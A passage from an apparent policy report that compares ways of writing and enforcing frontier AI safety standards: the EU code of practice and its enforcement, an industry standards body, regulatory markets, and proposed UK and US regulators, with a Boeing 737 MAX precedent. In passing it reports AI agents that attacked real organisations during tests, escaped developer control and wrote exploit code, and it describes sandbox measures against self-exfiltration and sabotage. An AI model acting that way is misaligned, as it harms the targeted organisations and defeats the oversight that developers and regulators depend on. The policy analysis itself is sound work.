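| When to look again? | After a ten-point rise in the puzzle score | At points the developer sets in advance; a new report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market |

The code is similarly flexible about safeguards, letting developers choose among its examples or use something else. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the examples, which include filtering training data, training a model to refuse certain requests and giving vetted users access before everyone else.

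The Act left the question of acceptable risk to the code, which left most of it to the developers. They must justify their limits to the AI Office, which is an improvement on a purely private policy. Still, neither the legislators nor the independent experts decided how much risk the public should accept.

The code is much more exact about reporting. A developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. This matches the advice of Schuett and colleagues, who thought reporting rules could be specific long before testing rules could.

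Vague testing rules do last longer than specific ones. The code is due for review at least every two years, and a list of hacking tasks would be out of date long before the next review.

### Complaints and replies

Corporate Europe Observatory, which had criticised industry's influence on European standards work, complained that the separate workshops gave developers privileged access to the chairs. In June 2025 Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati published *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, an article that *Regulating AI Agents* cites in discussing industry's influence on the code.

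The best reply to the complaint about access is that the Act had given developers and other groups different roles before the drafting began. It lets the AI Office invite developers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Developers' access also had a practical reason, since only they could tell the chairs whether a measure would work inside their companies. But neither point explains why consumer groups couldn't have had small workshops as well.

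Some critics won changes to the code. The third draft required developers to assess four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and similar weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It listed others, including risks to fundamental rights, that developers only had to consider. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made important duties voluntary. The final code kept the four mandatory assessments but also required developers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The Commission now counts threats to those rights among the harms that providers must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

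Companies complained mostly about the burden and the timing. Meta's Joel Kaplan said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties" and went far beyond the Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying much of the Act. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025.

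The Commission needed most of the large companies to sign the code. A voluntary code that no leading developer signs is of little use, so developers had some power over the text without having a vote. In the arithmetic on delegation, independent experts should be less biased than practitioners, but the need for signatures could bring back some of the practitioners' bias.

### What a signature is worth

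Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance and should have less administrative work and more legal certainty than others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. The Commission must also consider a developer's commitments under the code when setting a fine. But signing the code does not create a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards and for specifications the Commission writes.

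A developer that doesn't sign the code still has to obey the Act. It must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. The total overstates support for the safety rules, because the safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

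Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, and objected to the copyright rules. Meta signed nothing, although the Commission had said that signatories could opt out of individual chapters, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025). So either Meta objected to more of the code than xAI did, or it saw less value in the legal certainty that signing offered. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers aren't on the list of signatories either.

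Because Meta and the signatories must meet the same duties by different routes, comparing them could eventually help show whether the code makes a difference. However, companies that expect to comply anyway are more likely to sign, so better behaviour among signatories would not prove that the code caused it.

### The slower route through formal standards

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have taken much longer over a related task. In May 2023 the Commission asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not on general-purpose models. They missed the April 2025 deadline. That October they agreed to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to skip the usual final vote if an earlier one had been favourable.

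Late standards then delayed part of the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending partly on when the standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Legislators eventually passed amendments with fixed dates, which Help Net Security gives as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The earlier date is about four and a half years after the Commission's request.

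Membership explains part of the difference in speed. National standards bodies send experts, mostly from industry, to the joint committee and vote on its drafts. The committee has to build agreement across countries and industries, whereas the code's chairs could settle a dispute by choosing the wording themselves.

However, the standards bodies also had a harder job. A harmonised standard has to be precise enough to justify its presumption of conformity, whereas the code's drafters could write "state-of-the-art" without defining it. If they had needed to agree on forty hacking tasks and a release limit, nine months might not have been enough.

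The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate text, provided that no official standard is likely within a reasonable time. But when the high-risk standards ran late, the EU moved the legal deadline instead, which was probably easier than finding enough specialists to write replacements.

### Enforcement since August 2026

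The AI Office can now demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require safeguards, issue fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to begin with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

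For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the full fine of 3% would be $600 million. Running 149 attempts at each of the eight simulated networks would cost $12 million, which would be worth paying if running fewer carried more than a 2% chance of the full fine. But the AI Office would first have to show that fewer attempts were inadequate, and the code doesn't set a minimum number.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to the 24th. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some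 of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The summer's attacks then became the code's main test. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks on other organisations, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a press report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked both companies for more. ECO reports that Virkkunen told journalists developers had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A five-day reporting deadline cannot help much with that,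 because it starts only when the developer learns of an incident.

The Act's coverage of these incidents is disputed. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the attacks happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, say the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Act doesn't apply during testing but begins to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

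The Commission's position is sensible policy, because an escaped model can harm people whether or not it was on sale. Its legal basis is less secure, because if the Act applies only after an escape, it is unclear how a developer could have had a duty to prevent that escape. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports another possible argument, that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research.

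The code's drafters could not have solved this problem, because a code that explains how to meet a duty cannot extend that duty to activities the Act exempts. They did anticipate part of the danger, since the code mentions sandboxes (closed environments for running models) among its protections against insider threats, including a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage. A legislature that wants a sector body to write containment rules for tests first has to make sure that the law covers testing.

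OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code and still face the closest questioning, so signing evidently offers limited protection once something has gone wrong. Bengio, who chaired part of the drafting, also sits on the scientific panel that supports the AI Office, according to Punto Informatico. He can explain what the drafters meant but may find it harder than an outsider to conclude that the text was inadequate.

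*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that The Future Society and two other organisations have asked EU leaders to enforce the Act and the code fully and to build the capacity to check what developers declare about their own models. Benifei doubts that the AI Office has enough staff. Access to models can also be a problem. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model, following American export control orders.

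By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines under these rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

A formal decision could be the first real test of the code's wording. If the Commission found that a company had broken the code, it would have to say which measure the company broke and what it should have done. Other developers could then treat that as a more detailed standard. If the Commission found that a company had followed the code and still broken the Act, the code would need rewriting. A decision based only on the research exemption would reveal little about the drafting.

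Any of these outcomes could take years. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the Commission's procedural rules for such cases were still in draft in October. The draft would let certain investigative steps restart the five-year time limit on fines, up to a maximum of ten years. The code is due for review at least every two years, so the experts could have rewritten it several times before a court rules on the first version.

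## Three designs proposed for frontier AI: an industry body, licensed private bodies and a statutory regulator

In Europe, the regulator picked the experts who drafted the code. Proposals in the US and the UK would give the job of writing detailed standards to a body funded by developers, to competing private bodies with government licences, or to a public authority advised by a technical institute. The proposals also differ over who can overrule the drafters and what happens to a developer that doesn't meet the standards, and each has critics.

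A single case helps compare the three designs. Suppose the hypothetical cyber test is in force, so developers may not release a model that takes over any simulated network in more than 5% of attempts. A developer plans to release a model next month, but it has just taken over one of the networks in 8% of attempts.

### Hassabis's industry body

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon bypassed a safeguard in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said they had only asked it to read some code and fix the flaws, and that in one case it wrote code that exploited a flaw. The US commerce secretary put Fable 5 and another new model, Mythos 5, under export controls, which forced Anthropic to disable both worldwide, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. Anthropic replied that less capable rival models could do the same. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that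 it said had followed no rules or protocol.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable procedure the following month. A standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, would test the most advanced models for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Developers would pay for it and the federal government would oversee it. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community, but he listed no consumer members.

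At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, so the developer with the 8% result could still release its model. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the American market. This requirement would cover foreign and open models, but not start-ups or academic systems.

Thirty days is long enough to run the hypothetical test but leaves little time to act on the result. Testers would make 149 attempts on each of eight networks with safeguards off and another 149 with them on, or 2,384 in total. If each attempt took half a day, they would need about forty networks running at once all month. A developer that learned of a failure in the fourth week would have to postpone the release or rush the repair. A review just before release also does nothing about harm during development, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked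 real companies.

The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI quickly endorsed the plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed with its direction, but in June he had argued for a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage. He pointed out that comparable international bodies, such as the Basel committee on banking, worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them. Without a penalty, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's later, compulsory stage would address this objection, but his body would need Congress or the administration to act, and by then the companies might be comfortable with the voluntary arrangement.

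The plan also wouldn't limit the government's existing powers. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, warned that the June order had turned export controls into a tool officials could use against any company they found inconvenient. A developer could pass every test and still have to switch off its model, though passing would give it published evidence to cite in its defence.

A US body could keep Chinese developers' products off the American market, but once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. TechCentral adds that African governments would have no voice in the body, although its decisions would affect which models reach their countries.

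### The White House version

The Trump administration was considering something similar that July. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Wall Street firms and AI companies would have set the safety standards together.

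Including the banks has advantages. They are likely targets of AI-assisted hacking, and they can afford specialists who would notice if a test was too easy. They could therefore do some of the work of consumer members, and they would not need public funding to attend. But they would worry more about payment systems than about hospitals, and many of them invest in AI companies or lend to them.

The SEC was an odd choice of overseer because its work on securities markets does not prepare its staff to judge forty hacking tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded at the time. The plan left open who would pay, which tests the new agency would use and the SEC's exact role.

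It then stalled. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese account of the same events, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李). The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

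### The Standards Authority and the White House Accord

Those three companies went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. No launch had been confirmed by early December.

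The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write standards for outside testing before release and for incident reporting, spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide work with America's public AI institute, which some members thought lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group did not expect to cover Meta or most open-source developers in the first round.

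Unlike FINRA, the Standards Authority would have voluntary membership and no public regulator overseeing it. Its enforcement powers are undefined, so the developer with the 8% result might face bad publicity, expulsion or nothing. Only its members could overrule its drafters, unless a court or Congress intervened.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had already opposed an antitrust waiver for the largest companies, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A cartel would want rules that were expensive for newcomers, whereas weak self-regulation would burden no one much. Both men could be right about different clauses, since the authority might require an audit that only large companies can afford and set a release limit that none of them would ever exceed.

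On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and send the findings to an independent committee of its board. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no legal force or penalties and that no agency supervises it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

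The accord also doesn't specify what the auditors should test. They are to assess whether a company's controls work as intended, but this check is weak when the company sets its own limits. If a developer sets its release limit at 10% and its model's result is 8%, its controls have worked as intended. With an outside standard, the auditor could see that the limit was too high.

The Standards Authority could supply that standard, since the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But a body run by the three developers would then both write the standard and decide who may assess compliance with it. An independent majority on the board, as Hassabis first proposed, would reduce this problem considerably. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judges that the promises go little further than the companies' existing practices,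 and that the regular meetings could matter more. The signatories also acknowledge in the accord that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

### Regulatory markets

Another approach is to have several private regulators compete for customers. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They thought that governments lacked the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules, and that self-regulation left companies unaccountable to the public.

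In the licensing design, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies that show they can achieve them. Every developer must buy regulatory services from a licensed body, but it may choose which one and can switch to another. Each body writes its own detailed requirements and checks its clients. The government supervises the bodies instead of the developers, and can take away a body's licence if its methods don't achieve the outcomes.

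Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary alternative in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Private bodies licensed and overseen by the government would certify developers that opted in. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. A body that neglected its job could lose its licence, and its clients would then lose their protection.

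Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the developer with the 8% result would therefore have to fix the model or find a licensed body with a looser limit, while under Ball's it could release the model without a certificate and risk being held liable in court. A government could prevent the developer from seeking a looser limit by imposing the 5% ceiling on every licensed body and letting the bodies compete only on how they test.

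Ball's protection could leave victims without compensation. If a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital, the criminal may be untraceable or penniless, and the hospital would have lost its claim against the developer, the only party able to pay. Ball argues that developers cannot foresee everything their customers do, and that courts are a slow and unpredictable way to set safety standards. The point about courts is fair, but the hospital would still bear its losses. A compensation fund paid for by certified developers might help cover them.

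Supervising by outcomes is also much harder for frontier AI than for self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough to measure the rate. Suppose the government tolerates one serious incident per hundred years of a model's operation, and a licensed body oversees ten models. A body that meets this target has a 74% chance of having no incidents in three years. A body whose models have incidents at three times the target rate still has a 41% chance. Three years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that a body was meeting the target, so the government would have to examine the tests themselves.

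### How competition could raise or lower standards

A developer will choose a strict private regulator if strictness is worth the money. Suppose a thorough review costs $30 million more than a quick one, including delayed sales, and cuts the chance of a billion-dollar incident from 5% to 1%. The thorough review prevents $40 million of harm on average, so the public should want it.

But the developer compares the $30 million only with the harm it would have to pay for itself. If courts would make it pay for all the damage, the thorough review would save it $40 million, so it picks the thorough reviewer. If it would pay for only half, the review would save it $20 million, so it picks the quick one. Licensed bodies therefore win clients by being thorough only when developers would have to pay for more than 75% of the damage, and by being quick when the share is lower.

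A shield against lawsuits encourages developers to choose a quick reviewer. Ball's proposed shield would cover only misuse by customers, so a certified developer would still have a reason to test whether its own agents might escape. It would have much less reason to test whether criminals could use the model, though it might still fear bad publicity or losing the shield.

Competition can also raise standards by making good tests cheaper. If one body finds a way to do the thorough review for $15 million extra instead of $30 million, the dividing line falls to 37.5%, and the developer that would pay for half the damage now prefers the thorough review. A monopoly standards body would have less reason to look for such savings. Customers such as banks and hospitals could also raise standards by refusing to buy models certified by a body they didn't trust.

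If a licensed body can keep a client worth $10 million by passing a weak model, but would lose a licence worth $60 million if caught, cheating pays unless the government has more than a one-in-six chance of catching it. Retesting a quarter of certified models would give a 20% chance, just above that threshold, if each retest caught a bad pass four times out of five. But the simulated networks alone cost almost $12 million per model in a full test, more than the annual budget of America's public AI institute. The government could charge the licensed bodies a compulsory fee to cover retests, or use cheaper spot checks that would miss more bad passes.

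How a government rewards private regulators also matters. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han modelled this with evolutionary game theory and found that paying private regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire. Companies adjust their behaviour to how closely the regulators look, which leaves the regulators little reason to develop better tests. They recommended paying regulators by default and withholding the payment when a regulator misses unsafe behaviour it should have caught. The government would again need to be able to tell what the regulator should have caught.

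The small number of frontier developers makes all of this harder. If a licensed body has four clients, losing one could cost it a quarter of its income. If there are only two licensed bodies, closing one would give the other a monopoly, so the government may hesitate to close either. The government could avoid part of the problem by assigning developers to bodies instead of letting developers choose. Bodies would then have less reason to be lenient, but also less reason to make their tests cheaper.

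### California's laws and the next proposals

California has come closest to trying this design. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether models comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

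The registry and the verification framework address different problems. The state needs both good standards and good auditors, because an honest, independent auditor may have no precise standard to compare a model with, and a verification organisation with excellent tests may depend on one client for its income.

A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some claims for injury or property damage, much as Ball's scheme would. That provision mattered because, as the arithmetic above shows, the more legal protection a certificate brings, the more the state has to spend on checking the organisations that issue it.

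On 18 November, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included Hadfield. The group wants the state, not companies, to set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under its proposals, the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Most of the recommendations would presumably need new legislation.

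A baseline set by the state fits regulatory markets well, because Hadfield and Clark always wanted the government to decide the outcomes. A common minimum would stop a verification organisation from winning clients by applying a release limit of 10% where the state had set 5%. The organisation could still win them by using weak testers or allowing too few attempts, so the state minimum should cover both the release limit and the chance that testing misses a dangerous model.

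### A British regulator

On 18 November, a committee of British MPs called for a statutory regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The first is that acceptable harms and risk limits have not been defined. Others include the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports and halt deployment. The MPs concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. They added that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company and a public body disagree about a model's safety.

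Developers told MPs at the hearings that they would not release unsafe models, but they applied different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether their systems met them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

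The MPs want a bill in the next parliamentary session to set up a regulator distinct from the AI Security Institute. The regulator could require independent verification of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban deployment, and suspend a service. Ministers would set the acceptable level of risk, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. A sector body could still draft the technical clauses.

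The developer with the 8% result would have to keep its model off the British market until it had fixed the problem. The regulator could also intervene before the test, for example by pausing the work if the test network was insecure. A rule that applies only at release, such as the one in Hassabis's plan, would not allow this earlier intervention.

But enforcement would be hard outside Britain, and the committee notes that most leading developers have their headquarters in the US or China. A British regulator could probably keep a model from British customers or pause a test in London, but it could not easily stop a training run in California. The MPs therefore also want an international convention, though they insist that negotiating one should not delay safeguards in Britain.

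The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that a regulator for frontier AI may eventually be needed, but notes a debate over whether to create one soon or leave it to a later bill, because safety standards and the science of the risks are still immature. Ministers might hold interim powers until then. Immature science is a poor reason to delay giving a regulator access to models or requiring incident reporting, so the regulator could start with those and take on testing standards as they become usable.

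The need for coordination is another argument for a new regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no body coordinates their work. Its concerns are mostly privacy, discrimination and redress, so a regulator focused on frontier safety would address only some of them.

### Keeping the institute and the regulator apart

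The AI Security Institute has been useful even though it is not a regulator. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and brought skilled staff into government despite paying less than companies do. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill.

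That goodwill is one argument for keeping the institute separate. A developer might tell a friendly tester about an experiment that went wrong, but not if the tester could use the information to impose a fine. The two jobs also require different judgements. A tester reports that a model took over a network in 8% of attempts, while a regulator must decide whether a ban is lawful and proportionate. An organisation that did both might come under pressure to soften its findings to suit its decisions, or to defend an outdated test because it had already punished a company for failing it.

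Separation also allows the institute to criticise the regulator. If the regulator approved a weak standard from a sector body, the institute could publish evidence that it was weak. The institute would need its own budget and the freedom to publish, or a minister could suppress the evidence.

The goodwill argument has weakened because Anthropic has already declined to submit one major model for testing before release. If developers withhold models even from a body that cannot punish them, the government loses less by adding legal powers. The committee's arrangement would give the state a right of access while leaving room for informal cooperation, which a legal right cannot produce. Developers might still become more guarded with the institute if they expected it to pass everything to the regulator, so the law would need to specify which findings the institute must share.

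Separation also requires more money and staff. A regulator that relied entirely on the institute could not tell when the institute was wrong, and one that hired its own testers would compete with the institute for the same few people. It seems a reasonable compromise for the regulator to have a small technical team that can question the institute's tests without running them all itself.

In October, the AI Security Institute offered to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It also observed that risks were now appearing earlier, during development.

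### The standards promised for Miami

The institute has nonetheless taken on the job of drafting proposed standards, due before December's G20 meeting in Miami. According to 10 Downing Street, Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents; independent experts can check their work; and AI serves the public good. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" at the summit there on 27 and 28 November.

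The proposed standards do not seem to have appeared by 4 December. The day before, in Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan still said Britain would develop them with India and other countries. The government was not late, because the Miami meeting had not yet taken place.

King Charles presented another set of principles that day, the Dumfries House Principles for AI, at Buckingham Palace before executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies. One of them is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Companies can easily welcome that principle because nobody has yet defined "proportionate" or "foreseeable". The principles are not meant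 to shape future regulation.

The institute's proposals will be more useful if they are specific enough for others to dispute. Four guardrails may be enough for a summit declaration, but a sector body needs to know whether "independent experts can check" means access for a week through a public interface or for three months inside the company. Publishing the detail as a proposal also lets other governments and consumer groups object before any law depends on it, when it is easier to change. However, an early draft from a respected institute may become the default only because nobody else has written one.

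### An American regulator

Anthropic wants a statutory regime too, but the one in its draft bill is weaker than the agency Amodei described in June. The bill would cover only the largest developers, who would test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

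To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that a disaster was foreseeable and close, and that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model, and the department could not act alone the way the commerce secretary did against Fable 5.

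The 8% result probably wouldn't satisfy a judge. It shows that a model can take over one simulated network, and the judge would want to know how that leads to a billion dollars of real damage. Under this bill, a detailed standard would serve as evidence in a lawsuit but wouldn't limit release. The safeguard against arbitrary government action is valuable, especially after June, but Congress could also provide it by letting a regulator enforce published limits immediately and giving the developer a quick appeal to a judge.

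Amodei returned to the subject in November in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. IBTimes UK reports that his principles for legislation covered testing, risk assessment, auditing and outside evaluation, and that he also wanted ways to control how fast frontier AI advances. Controlling the pace goes beyond the bill's main provisions and would require a public authority to exercise considerable judgement, because hacking tests cannot determine how fast an industry should move.

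The White House has shown little interest in such an authority. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, said there would be no equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration for AI. The Standards Authority's working group later discussed him as a possible leader, though it may not have approached him. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, so California's experiment might end before anyone could learn much from it.

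### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the detail | Who can overrule them | What happens to a developer that fails | Who objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | A body with a majority of independent experts on its board | The federal government | Nothing at first; later, no entry to the US market | Wheeler, because it starts as voluntary; Amodei, who preferred a federal agency |
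| White House plan of July 2026 | A new agency, with AI companies and Wall Street | The SEC, in a role still undefined | Undecided | Zuckerberg and Huang opposed new federal oversight |
| Standards Authority | A body set up by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Nobody outside, short of a court or new law | Undecided | Gomez, who sees a cartel; Gates, who thinks self-regulation insufficient |
| Regulatory markets | Competing licensed bodies | The government, by setting outcomes and revoking licences | It must fix the model or satisfy another licensed body | Bova and colleagues warn that badly designed rewards would defeat the purpose |
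| Ball's private governance | Licensed bodies that developers may choose to join | The government, by revoking licences | It gets no certificate and no protection from misuse lawsuits | Victims of misuse would have reason to, since they lose a claim |
| Commons committee's regulator | Ministers set the limits on the institute's evidence; others could draft the tests | Parliament and the courts | The regulator can delay, ban or suspend its model | Some would wait until safety standards mature |
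| Anthropic's draft bill | Mostly developers, in their own safety plans, with outside review | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge | A judge can halt the model, but only for a very large and near-term risk | Critics of the 50-casualty threshold |

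## What happened when other industries were trusted with the details

Several of these designs copy other industries. Hassabis based his on the brokers' self-regulatory organisation, and the agency Amodei wanted in June resembles the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new aircraft. David Victor, a policy professor at UC San Diego, recommends nuclear power as a model in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). Companies in aviation, nuclear power and finance have done part of their regulators' work, with very different results.

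### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA writes the safety rules for aircraft and decides whether a new model meets them. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing itself chose which of its employees did this work, and they reported to Boeing managers. There were about 1,500 of them, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

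The FAA could have checked any part of the 737 MAX itself, but it checked less as the project went on. It first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans, which described how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system that pushed its nose down automatically if a sensor showed the nose too high. Boeing let the system act on a single sensor. During flight testing, Boeing made it about four times as powerful, and the inspector general later found that key FAA engineers had not known. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a false activation within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten, and Boeing did not tell the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation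 and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors the investigators identified, including production pressure, faulty design assumptions and conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

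Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing wanted a plane that airlines could fly without retraining their pilots in simulators, and it would have wanted that under any certification system. An FAA engineer who had seen the final design might have objected to the single sensor, but the FAA's own decisions were also unreliable. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as Boeing's engineering and secrecy. However, a panel of experts appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective and should continue.

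Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and manufacturers face penalties for interfering with those employees or hiding safety-critical information. Before delegating decisions about critical design features, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

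Boeing's employees checked compliance with rules the FAA had written, so the case is more about who should run a test than who should draft it. It supports the clause in the hypothetical cyber standard that gives outsiders at least half of the attempts. It also supports the clause on retesting, since the most dangerous version of Boeing's system was not the one that key FAA engineers had in mind.

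### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It writes performance standards, sends teams that include other operators' staff to inspect each plant, and rates what they find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) kept its powers to license plants, inspect them and shut them down.

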